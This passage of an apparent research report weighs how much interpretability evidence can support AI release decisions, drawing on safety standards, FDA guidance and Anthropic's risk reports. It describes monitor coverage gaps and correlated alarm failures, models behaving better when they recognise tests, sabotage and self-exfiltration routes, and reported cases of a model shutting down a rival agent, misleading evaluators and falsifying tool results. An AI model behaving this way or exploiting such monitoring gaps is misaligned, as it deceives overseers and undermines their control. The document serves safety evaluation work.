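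The output is a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool goes in level 1 if its faults cannot affect safety, or if the engineers are highly confident of catching them. It goes in level 2 if their confidence is medium, and in level 3 if it is lower. Tools in level 1 need no further justification. For the others, the manufacturer must show why it trusts the tool, for example by testing it or examining how its supplier developed it. The choice of method also depends on how dangerous a failure of the car part would be.

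A program that labels features automatically is a tool in this sense. It would belong in level 1 when people use its labels for browsing, because they can catch most errors by reading the example texts, and the remaining errors matter little. If a safety team uses the same program to choose which features to monitor before a release, it would belong in level 3. A wrong label may then keep the monitor from flagging deception, and the team would see the same result if the model were honest. The team could bring the program down to level 2 by regularly running the monitor on conversations known to be deceptive, which would make wrong labels easier to notice, though no less common.

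### Influence and consequence

Medical device makers use computer simulations as evidence, for instance of the forces on an implant. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a standard, V&V 40, for deciding how far to trust such a simulation. Its users state the question they have to answer and the simulation's role in answering it, called the context of use. They then judge the simulation's influence, which is how much it contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and the decision's consequence, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Together these give the model risk, and the higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence for the simulation must be.

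The US Food and Drug Administration has adapted this approach for AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It does not cover drug discovery or office work such as drafting a submission. The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk from V&V 40, while noting that engineers wrote that standard for physics-based models. It recommends seven steps:

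1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The strictness of the tests, the pass marks, the degree of oversight and the amount of documentation should all be "commensurate with the AI model risk". The company writes its plan after assessing the risk and before running the tests, so it cannot easily choose the pass mark to suit the result.

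The FDA guidance is apparently still a draft. A US health department database listed it as one in late July 2026, more than a year after the comment period closed. The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists it alongside ten principles on AI that the agency and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that those principles also recommend a risk-based approach. The guidance's future may depend on who runs the FDA. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could depart from them if they complied with the law in another way.

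### One feature in two uses

The FDA's draft covers AI models that supply evidence, not claims about a model's internals, but the combination of influence and consequence works for both. Suppose a company wants to rely on the claim that its "deception" feature activates whenever the model deceives someone. It could use the feature as one of five alarms, or it could release the model solely because the feature stayed inactive during testing. If the claim is false and nothing else catches the problem, the consequence is the same in both uses: customers end up with a deceptive model. But the claim has more influence on the decision in the second use, where it is the only evidence.

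V&V 40 leaves influence to judgement, but the illustrative costs used for the release decision allow a rough calculation. As the only ground for release, the feature has the full cost ratio of 10,000:1, and from a prior of 0.9 the evidence must favour the claim by 1,111 to 1. As one of five alarms, it causes harm only if the other four also miss the deception. If each of them misses 20% of cases independently, the probability that all four miss is

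0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

The cost ratio falls to 16:1, and the evidence needs to favour the claim by only about 1.8 to 1.

This depends heavily on independence. Suppose that in 10% of cases something defeats all the alarms at once, perhaps because the model recognises that someone is monitoring it. The probability that the other four miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.101.

The cost ratio is then about 1,014:1, and the evidence must favour the claim by 113 to 1. A company whose five alarms all use the same autoencoder may be in this position without knowing it. Before it rates the influence of any one alarm as low, it should run all five on the same deceptive conversations and count how often they miss the same ones.

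### Interpretability claims graded by evidence

Several proposals would grade interpretability claims themselves. They discuss safety-critical uses but base the grades on the strength of the evidence rather than on the stakes.

The most detailed rules on wording come from an online framework, Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity*. Researchers must declare whether a claim is about which components carry a behaviour, what procedure they follow, or what problem they solve. The framework's running example is an attention head in GPT-2 small that helps to complete sentences such as the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. As the evidence accumulates, researchers may use stronger wording:

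| Evidence | Strongest wording allowed |
|---|---|
| Removing the head damages the task | The head is necessary for the task |
| The head's weights also have a copying pattern | The head carries out a copying operation |
| Swapping its activations between inputs also has the effects that a stated algorithm predicts | The head carries out the name-moving step of that algorithm |
| Behavioural tests across different model designs also support the claim | The head solves part of the problem of finding the right name |

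Researchers must also test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and report how many circuits perform about as well as the one they found. According to Mechanistic Validity, no published interpretability paper reports that number. Mahale's thousands of circuits for the same task suggest the number could be large.

Under a separate proposal, an "evidence profile" for each feature records its signal quality (how well it predicts a behaviour), causal validation by ablation and steering, and specificity. For example, a feature for malicious cyber planning might predict that behaviour well and pass the causal tests, but lack specificity because it also activates during compiler optimisation and hacking competitions. The experiments would still be valid, but the feature may represent long technical reasoning in general, and a monitor built on it would raise alarms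 about innocent programmers.

Evidence profiles put specificity last, after causal validation. This order seems wrong for a monitor. A monitor does not need a causal signal, so its builders should test specificity even if they never run an ablation. The right order of tests depends on the use, which an evidence profile leaves to the reader.

Good test results may not support a causal claim if the method's assumptions are false. Activation patching, for example, assumes the patch does not work through a dormant route. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to list such assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or explain what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They would also require the abstract to state whether the paper makes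 a causal claim and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section of this kind. Five treated a performance measure, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions. Three more did so with caveats. The other two kept them apart, and both were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (their agreement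 score was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance).

One of the assumptions they list matters for claims that a mechanism is absent. If removing a component has no effect, the model may still contain the mechanism, spread over many components. In a disclosure section, a company would have to explain why it had ruled this out.

Claims also need revising when the assumptions or evidence behind them change. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that records what each interpretability claim depends on, including assumptions, experiments and individual plots. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would lower the score of every claim that depends on it and alert the people who follow those claims. AI agents would trace long chains of dependence, and people would check their work. Without such alerts, a release team might rely for months on a result that specialists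 had already abandoned.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit using a model that detects heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors fix the exact version of the model and data, read a sample of the altered prompts, and check that the alterations change the answer while the text stays fluent. These steps would be much the same for a toy network. None of these proposals requires stronger evidence for a hospital or a release committee than for a student. Someone still has to combine their rules about evidence with a scheme like V&V 40 that starts from the decision.

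### The open-box objection

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge of a model's mechanism, however good, should not decide whether an organisation may use the model. They accept that such knowledge is relevant evidence, but say that treating it as the decisive condition is a fallacy.

They argue that because a model's abilities are uneven, approval should apply to a particular use rather than to the model in general. In one field experiment, management consultants with access to AI did better on many tasks, but on a task beyond the AI's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. They also point out that hospitals and regulators let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to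 withdraw her licence.

They would authorise an AI system for a use only if six components are in place:

- most real use falls within the approved domain
- somebody can check the outputs
- the deployer monitors for failures after release
- a named party is accountable
- affected people can obtain reasons and appeal
- there are set conditions for restricting or withdrawing the system.

Each component v scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is

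VC_min = min(v₁, …, v₆),

so a system with five components in place and no procedure for withdrawal scores 0. A pass only allows the responsible institution to consider the system, and does not oblige it to approve.

Evidence tiers are compatible with most of this. Each tier is also tied to a use, and a company that relies on interpretability for only a small part of a decision needs only modest evidence about mechanisms. The conflict is over the highest tier, where an interpretability claim would be the main ground for release. Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that evidence about mechanisms is necessary where no other signal is reliable. They deny that such evidence is sufficient, citing a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal representations detected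 hazards and how well its outputs dealt with them.

That gap is good evidence that people can understand a problem without being able to correct it. It is less relevant to a release decision, because a company that detects deception can hold the model back without knowing how to repair it. The comparison with surgeons is also weak because a hospital can usually see when a surgeon's patients do badly, whereas a deceptive model may conceal its failures. Monitoring is also scarce in practice. Konrad and colleagues report that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA had a prospective study for surveillance after release.

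Konrad and colleagues' minimum rule is still useful for the conditions around a release. Independent tests can compensate for one another's weaknesses, but no amount of testing compensates for having nobody with the authority to withdraw the model. Neither approach would permit release at present, because no interpretability method has shown the required detection power. If one did, a tier based only on the strength of the evidence would permit release, while Konrad and colleagues would also ask who monitors the model and who can withdraw it. Adding those conditions to the highest tier removes most of the disagreement.

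### Tiers for the four uses

The following table is this report's own synthesis, and no laboratory, regulator or standards body has adopted it. It combines the idea of grading by use, taken from the industrial schemes, with tests from interpretability research.

| Use | Permitted wording | Required tests | Who checks | What triggers re-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | "Suggested label: legal text" | A score on texts that the explainer did not see; examples of weak as well as strong activations | The reader | A counterexample, or any plan to use the label for something else |
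| Forming hypotheses | "On these prompts, removing X reduced Y" | An intervention with a control; the same analysis on a randomised model; several defensible settings; a list of assumptions | The researchers, then another team before others build on the result | A failed replication, a false assumption, or a move to another model |
| One alarm among several | "The alarm caught n of N planted cases and gave f false alarms on M harmless ones" | Miss and false-alarm rates, including difficult harmless texts such as fiction about liars; a count of cases that several alarms miss together | Staff who did not build the alarm | New training, new kinds of input, a miss that another safeguard reveals, or the removal of another alarm |
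| Main ground for release | "This search found no mechanism of kind K in parts P, and its detection power for planted flaws of kind K is at least d" | Everything above that bears on the claim; blind trials on flaws planted by an opposing team; evidence that those flaws resemble natural ones; a likelihood ratio that meets the threshold set beforehand; behavioural tests; plans for monitoring and withdrawal | Outside reviewers with full access and no interest in the release date | Any change to the model, the search tools or the deployment; any new miss; signs that the model recognises tests; a fixed expiry date |

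The wording in the bottom row never becomes "the model has no mechanism for deceiving its developers". A release committee may conclude something close to that after weighing all its evidence, but that would be the committee's judgment rather than a result of the search. Keeping K, P and d in the sentence lets the committee see what the search did not cover.

The two safety uses differ most clearly in the number of trials they need. With the stakes assumed earlier for the alarm, catching five out of five planted flaws would be enough, if the flaws were representative and there were no false alarms. If all five alarms shared the 10% chance of failing together, the number of trials needed would rise to about 340. The release needs about 3,300 trials, and no published method has come near that number. For now, the bottom row mainly means that a company must find other grounds for release.

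The last column matters because a claim can become false without anyone making a mistake. For example, further training may change what a feature represents. According to GMP Compliance's *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI*, the FDA's draft similarly emphasizes regularly assessing a model's performance and documenting changes that could affect the output. Removing another alarm is a less obvious trigger. The feature is as reliable as before but has more influence, so the old evidence may no longer be enough.

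Somebody also has to decide which row applies, and a company in a hurry has reasons to choose a low one.

### Whether a checklist gives false assurance

A table like this encourages box-ticking, and safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what the company already wanted to do. They connect it with a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is, and would treat their own guidelines as one consideration among many. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would meet their disclosure rule with boilerplate.

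The worry is justified wherever a reviewer can satisfy a requirement by writing something down. Even the minimum rule in *The Open-Box Fallacy* has this weakness. A component scores 1 if it is present and documented, and a monitoring plan can be both without detecting anything. Konrad and colleagues respond to a related criticism, that their scores would create false precision, by pointing to independent assessment and to publishing the full profile, including the evaluators' disagreements. Those measures help readers notice a bad score, but they would not reveal that a well-written plan does not work.

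A better protection is to test the checklist like any other detector. Suppose a company mixes 20 labels it knows are false into the batch awaiting approval for use in alarms, without telling the reviewers, and they approve four. A true label is then at most about five times as likely to be approved as a false one, even if the reviewers approve every true label. If they approve 16 of the false labels, that ratio is at most 1.25, and approval is almost no evidence that a label is true, however thorough the paperwork looks. The company can report these figures with each approval so that later readers know how strong the evidence is.

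This exercise has the same limit as model organisms, since the company can plant only the kinds of false claim it has thought of. It also works better for labels, which are plentiful, than for release decisions, which are few and differ from one another. For a release, Feakins and colleagues would begin the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until the company retires the model, recording the hazards found and the decisions made along the way. Reviewers could then see whether a failed check had ever changed the design or delayed the launch, which a file assembled in the final week could not show.

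## What interpretability evidence has contributed to release decisions

A company may use interpretability when preparing a release even if it cannot yet base the release decision on an interpretability claim. Anthropic has described several such uses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers used interpretability to check whether the company's behavioural tests accurately represented the model.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

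A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. While assessing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activation patterns that represented being tested, and measured more misbehaviour when they ran behavioural tests on the altered model.

The experiment supports the claim that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. Because it is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But suppressing any direction can disturb a model enough to make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can control for this by suppressing random directions of the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally, in 3% with a random direction suppressed, and in 8% with test recognition suppressed. Disturbance then explains about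 one of the six extra percentage points, and test recognition about five.

This evidence counted against the model. Without the experiment, Sonnet 4.5's scores would have looked better and Anthropic would have had less reason to hesitate, so the decision to release the model cannot have depended on the experiment. The experiment was useful because it showed how far to trust the other evidence, and Anthropic used the technique again in later assessments.

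Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model released in February 2026, calls test recognition the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. The company again steered the model to inhibit features that might lead it to believe it was being tested, and ran most of the evaluations that mattered to its conclusions both with and without the steering. It also made the tests more realistic by using the real instructions and tools of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in many of them and by filtering out implausible messages from the simulated user. The researchers also relied heavily on observations from training and early internal use, where there was no test to recognise.

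Opus 4.6 was about as likely as its predecessor to reason openly about being tested. Anthropic found that recognising tests had a moderate effect on the model's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful instructions. The company concluded that this recognition was not causing its tests to miss important problems, citing both its interpretability tools, which included steering, and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Without the steering results, that conclusion would be weaker but would probably still stand, because the pilot data would remain.

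Like searches for mechanisms, steering experiments of this kind are easier to interpret when they find an effect, such as the rise in Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, than when they find none. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may still recognise the test in a way the steering doesn't affect. A company that reports "no difference with steering" needs to show that the steering stopped the model from recognising tests, for example by asking the steered model to sort test conversations from real ones. If the model still sorts them well, its unchanged behaviour is very weak evidence that recognising tests makes no difference to how it behaves.

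Models that recognise tests can also behave worse in them than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. The researchers were surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the absolute rates were wrong. Developers can't correct for test recognition by adjusting every score by a fixed amount, because the error may run in either direction. They have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test, and steering is one of the few ways to do this without building a more convincing test.

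### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a list of feature strengths, which somebody then has to label. A natural language autoencoder describes it in a passage of ordinary text. It has two parts. The first, V, turns an activation h into a text t, and the second, R, turns the text back into an activation:

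t = V(h), ĥ = R(t).

The closer the reconstruction ĥ is to the original activation h, the more of the activation's information the text must have carried. An auditor can read the text directly, without consulting a catalogue or guessing what a set of examples has in common.

Anthropic's researchers tested the method in an auditing game with a model organism. Auditors with the tool succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without it. This improvement of at least fourfold is good evidence that the texts contain useful information about the model, but the success rate is far too low to clear a model. Even with a 15% success rate and no false alarms, an unsuccessful audit would multiply the odds that the model has no flaw by less than 1.2.

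The researchers also warn that the texts can include invented details. Suppose an activation carries the information that the user is a doctor, and the first part writes "the user is a doctor in Leeds". If the second part ignores the city, it can rebuild the activation equally well, and the reconstruction score won't reveal the mistake. Deleting "in Leeds" and rebuilding again would show whether the second part uses those words. But even if the rebuilt activation became worse, the two parts might have come to use "Leeds" as a private code for something else. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text carries information, but not that its sentences are true.

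These errors may be easier to believe than a bad feature label. A label such as "responds to legal text" is plainly somebody's summary, but a fluent paragraph about what the model predicts its user will do next reads like the model's own account. Auditors can guard against this by using the text only as a lead. If it mentions a hidden instruction, they can look for that instruction in the prompt or the training data, or change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. A finding confirmed this way no longer depends on the autoencoder, and an invented detail wastes only the auditors' time. This use counts as forming hypotheses under the tiers for the four uses.

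The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested produced descriptions that mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Natural language autoencoders may be more useful when the transcript shows less, such as when a model internally represents that it may be in a test but its output doesn't mention this.

### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4.6

In the sabotage report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that it pursues consistently across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic thought its case was weaker for context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in certain situations. It did not claim that Opus 4.6 has no mechanism for deceiving anyone, and its own assessment found that the model sometimes deceives people locally, for example by falsifying the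 results of a software tool that has failed.

The main argument is that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals, that the alignment assessment found no sign of them, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from the assessment. To support its view that its safeguards are adequate, Anthropic also claims that the model has limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans. It considered none of these claims sufficient alone, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

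Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools that use AI agents. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in a wide range of contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts its researchers studied.

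Those two judgements are estimates of detection power, though Anthropic attached no numbers to them. If "likely" means an 80% chance of detection, and there are no false alarms, the clean result favours the absence of broad goals by 5 to 1. For context-dependent misalignment, with a detection power below 50%, the result favours absence by less than 2 to 1. Anthropic did well to separate the two cases, since a reader told only that the interpretability team had found nothing might have been equally confident about both.

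Anthropic's figures for its audits do little to validate the interpretability work. In the game with the hidden objective, human investigators used a subset of the methods that the company later applied to Opus 4.6. The other exercises mostly tested an automated audit of behaviour. One used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had learned subtle misbehaviour in a realistic variant of the company's training. The audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models, and a short manual review found highly concerning deception in each. The review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models, because of how the researchers had trained them. Catching four out of four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%, and the exercise tested a different method from the interpretability investigation. The estimate for that investigation therefore rests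 mainly on the judgement of the people who carried it out.

### Would the conclusion survive without it?

Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment from them. It compares this limit to neuroscience, which cannot rule out deception in people either. It therefore looks for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

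Anthropic considered eight ways in which sabotage by the model might lead to a catastrophe, so the removal test can be applied to each one separately. For each, Anthropic judged how much reassurance comes from the model's lack of any inclination to do it and how much comes from monitoring and related safeguards. Interpretability is relevant to the judgment about the model's inclination.

| Route to catastrophe | Frequency and complexity of the actions needed | Reassurance from lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring and related safeguards |
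|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back effort on safety research | High frequency, low complexity | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting flaws in code to help later models | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Moderate |
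| Copying itself out and operating alone | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Weak |

The first row depends most clearly on evidence about what the model is inclined to do. If a model put slightly less effort into safety research than into other work, each lapse would look like an ordinary mistake, so a monitor would flag little. But the model would have to hold back in a great many conversations to do real damage, and Anthropic thinks its interpretability researchers would probably have caught a goal that was active so widely. Evidence from the model's internals is therefore most useful for this row.

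Interpretability evidence is much less useful where a few actions might be enough to cause serious harm. A model could plant a flaw in important code under conditions that arise only a handful of times and may never have arisen during the investigation. Monitoring is also weaker for rare events. Anthropic's automatic monitoring of internal Claude Code use covered at least 10% of the prompts from most users. At exactly 10% coverage, even a perfect classifier would have only a 10% chance of catching a single bad action, and it would take 22 independent bad actions to bring the chance of catching at least one to 90%. For these cases Anthropic relies on other obstacles, including human review of code and the model's difficulty in carrying out complicated plans without making noticeable errors.

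Anthropic also used a different kind of evidence, the text in which the model reasons before answering. In one test, the researchers replaced this text with a paraphrase, which should have destroyed any information hidden in the choice of words. The model solved mathematics problems just as well. The company has little confidence that such text gives a complete account of a model's reasons. It argues only that Opus 4.6 cannot do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without some legible sign of it in the text. For detecting elaborate plots, that weaker claim is probably more useful than several weeks of reading features.

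Without the open-ended interpretability investigation, Anthropic would still have had the prior expectations, the behavioural tests, the pilot use, the reasoning text and the safeguards. Its rating would probably have been the same, and the people who approved the release would probably still have approved it. Removing the steering as well would weaken the evidence more, because some of the behavioural results would then be open to the objection that the model knew it was being tested.

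Anthropic had planned to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch, so the report could not have informed outside scrutiny of the launch. The alignment assessment that the report summarises came first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's 11 February version with access to the unredacted text, then a revised version of 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clearly represented but thought that additional analysis could improve some parts.

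Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February places the same argument in an assessment of the company's activities as a whole rather than one model. It gives sabotage the same rating, and its summary lists monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as the current protections without naming interpretability separately. The company concluded that its continued development and deployment would benefit society on balance, since the risks were low and its position allowed it to do a number of potentially beneficial things. This is a judgement about how bad false acceptance and false rejection would be, though the summary quantifies neither. An outsider who gives less weight to the benefits of Anthropic staying at the frontier would require stronger evidence from the same audits.

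### More capable models

By April 2026 Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it used heavily inside the company and released to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats the risk as the product of whether the model would attempt one of the harmful actions and whether the attempt would succeed. The evidence on whether it would make an attempt comes from the alignment audit, pilot use, checks on the training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. The update does not list interpretability as a separate source of this evidence.

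Interpretability evidence appears in the discussion of what to expect of Mythos Preview before looking at the model itself. Anthropic argued that its earlier models would have been very unlikely to hide dangerous goals without leaving some warning signs, and added that the "limited" interpretability work on recent models was a further reassurance. This evidence about older models is used to support the claim that training of this general kind tends to produce models without dangerous goals, and it is only as well validated as the earlier investigations were. Anthropic gave the comparison with earlier models less weight than before because the gap in capability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. The interpretability evidence from those models should be given less weight for the same reason.

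A calculation shows how much a direct investigation might contribute. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting sabotage, and an attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. The risk of successful sabotage is then 0.05%. If a search that would detect 80% of models that would attempt sabotage finds nothing, the chance of an attempt falls to about 0.2%, and the risk to about 0.01%. This assumes that a model able to evade the search would be no better than others at evading the safeguards, which is doubtful because the same skill might serve for both.

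Internal evidence would be most useful for detecting misalignment that other checks miss. Anthropic lists three kinds that might leave no trace in the data from the later stages of training, so that monitoring this data would not reveal them. A model might keep a bad habit from its first stage of training, or generalise badly from examples that each look harmless. It might also deliberately produce good examples while reasoning in a way nobody can detect. Anthropic expected the first two to be less severe, since they should not make a model strategic or covert. It relied on the alignment assessment and monitoring of real use to cover what the training checks had missed.

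The company rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors made this model dangerous, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### The August 2026 assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2. It has a more formal argument, built from numbered claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where "pervasive" corresponds roughly to the coherent goals of the earlier reports. Four supporting claims sit beneath it:

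- Claim 3.1: experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely
- Claim 3.2: experience with training models to be misaligned on purpose suggests that it is somewhat unlikely
- Claim 3.3: it is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it
- Claim 3.4: it is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

Internal evidence belongs under Claim 3.4, if anywhere, so it can be at most one part of one of the four supports. None of the four is as strong as the conclusion. Anthropic combines them to get from "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", and this works only to the extent that the supports can fail independently.

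Four independent lines of evidence that each favoured the absence of misalignment by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 81 to 1. As with the five alarms, a shared weakness would greatly weaken the combined evidence. If one misaligned model in ten were skilled enough to get past all four, the ratio would fall to 9 to 1.

Anthropic addresses this possibility in Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, and the first limitation the company lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts both that this would weaken behavioural evaluations as evidence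 about alignment and that its methods for measuring test recognition are imperfect.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news article, attributes the change to models' behaviour in evaluations. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Mythos 5 also misled evaluators about the quality of its work. The change fits Redwood Research's view that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural before people will act on it. A feature for hostility to rivals might have given an earlier warning, but evaluators would have had to interpret it, whereas they could observe the shutdown directly.

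### The outside review

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

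A reviewer may think an argument has gaps and still accept its conclusion, perhaps because the models do not seem capable enough to cause a catastrophe whatever their goals. But readers learn little from a review of this scope about whether the interpretability evidence is sound. Reviewers who see only the company's document can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they cannot search the model themselves or check whether the investigators looked in the right places. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access than they had.

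### When silence is evidence

One criticism of the August assessment is that Anthropic has not seen signs of severe hidden misalignment and takes this as a reason to think there is none.

The absence of signs is a good reason if the signs would probably have appeared, just as a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when it was more likely to detect its target. The criticism should therefore focus on how Anthropic knows the signs would have appeared, which leads back to Claim 1.

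Part of the support for Claim 1 comes from tests of covert ability. In the version for Opus 4.6, researchers told the model to complete a secret side task while seeming to work only on its main one. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when a monitor could see its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught, since it would have to succeed repeatedly. The inference is reasonable if failures are noticeable, but the other 82% is not a detection rate, because in some failures the model may only have failed to finish the side task. Anthropic did not regard the test as strong evidence and had no human results for comparison. A second test examined whether the model could misbehave so rarely that no evaluation would show it. This test did not draw out the model's full ability, and Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

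The argument that the model could not hide bad goals is also partly circular, because it relies on an argument that the model has none. A model with hidden goals could deliberately do badly on tests of covert ability. Anthropic admitted that this is harder to rule out for sabotage tests than for mathematics or programming, where training rewards good performance. It thought deliberate underperformance unlikely because its training was unlikely to produce a model with such goals.

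The best reply to this charge of circularity is historical. Early models were too unreliable to hide a goal across millions of conversations, so a clean record was good evidence that they had none. Each later model came from similar training and was only somewhat more capable, so we would expect some model to hide its goals badly and get caught before a later one learned to hide them well. Anthropic makes this argument when it says that a model at the level of Opus 4.6 or below would be very unlikely to adopt a strategy of lying low without any intermediate failures. If that is right, the reasoning is not circular, because it starts from models whose failures people could see.

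The reply depends on small steps between models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that the step to Mythos Preview was a large one. It also depends on people noticing the intermediate failures, which they do not always do promptly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in July 2026 for signs that its models had reached real systems, it missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Even so, the historical argument is considerably better than the slogan about absence suggests, and it was probably the strongest part of the case for the models of early 2026.

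Defenders can add that critics get most of their material from the published assessments, in which Anthropic named missing tests, errors in its own processes and assumptions that might be false. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company was volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. These disclosures help other people estimate how likely a search is to detect a problem, though they don't make detection more likely.

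### Where internal evidence would fit

In 2024, researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and several other organisations set out four arguments a developer could make in a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it might scheme but could not do serious harm by it, that the developer's controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried, or that the model is aligned with the developer's intentions and so would not try.

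Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 uses something like all four arguments. The two arguments from inability are the easiest to support with ordinary tests, but both stop holding as models improve. After that, a developer has to rely on its controls or on the model's alignment. The argument from controls depends least on interpretability, because a developer can test its controls by instructing a model to attack them. A reliable way of reading a model's goals would help the argument from alignment most, because a capable model with bad intentions could produce all the right behaviour.

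The 2024 sketch described a safety case based mainly on interpretability. In Anthropic's actual assessments, interpretability has a supporting role among many other kinds of evidence. This is closer to what Nanda, at Google DeepMind, recommends than to the "brain scan" that Amodei hopes for.

OpenAI's published approach gives internal evidence less prominence still. The company describes three ways in which it currently measures alignment:

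- fixed sets of tests for known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users about obstacles
- observation of models during training and in real use
- AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

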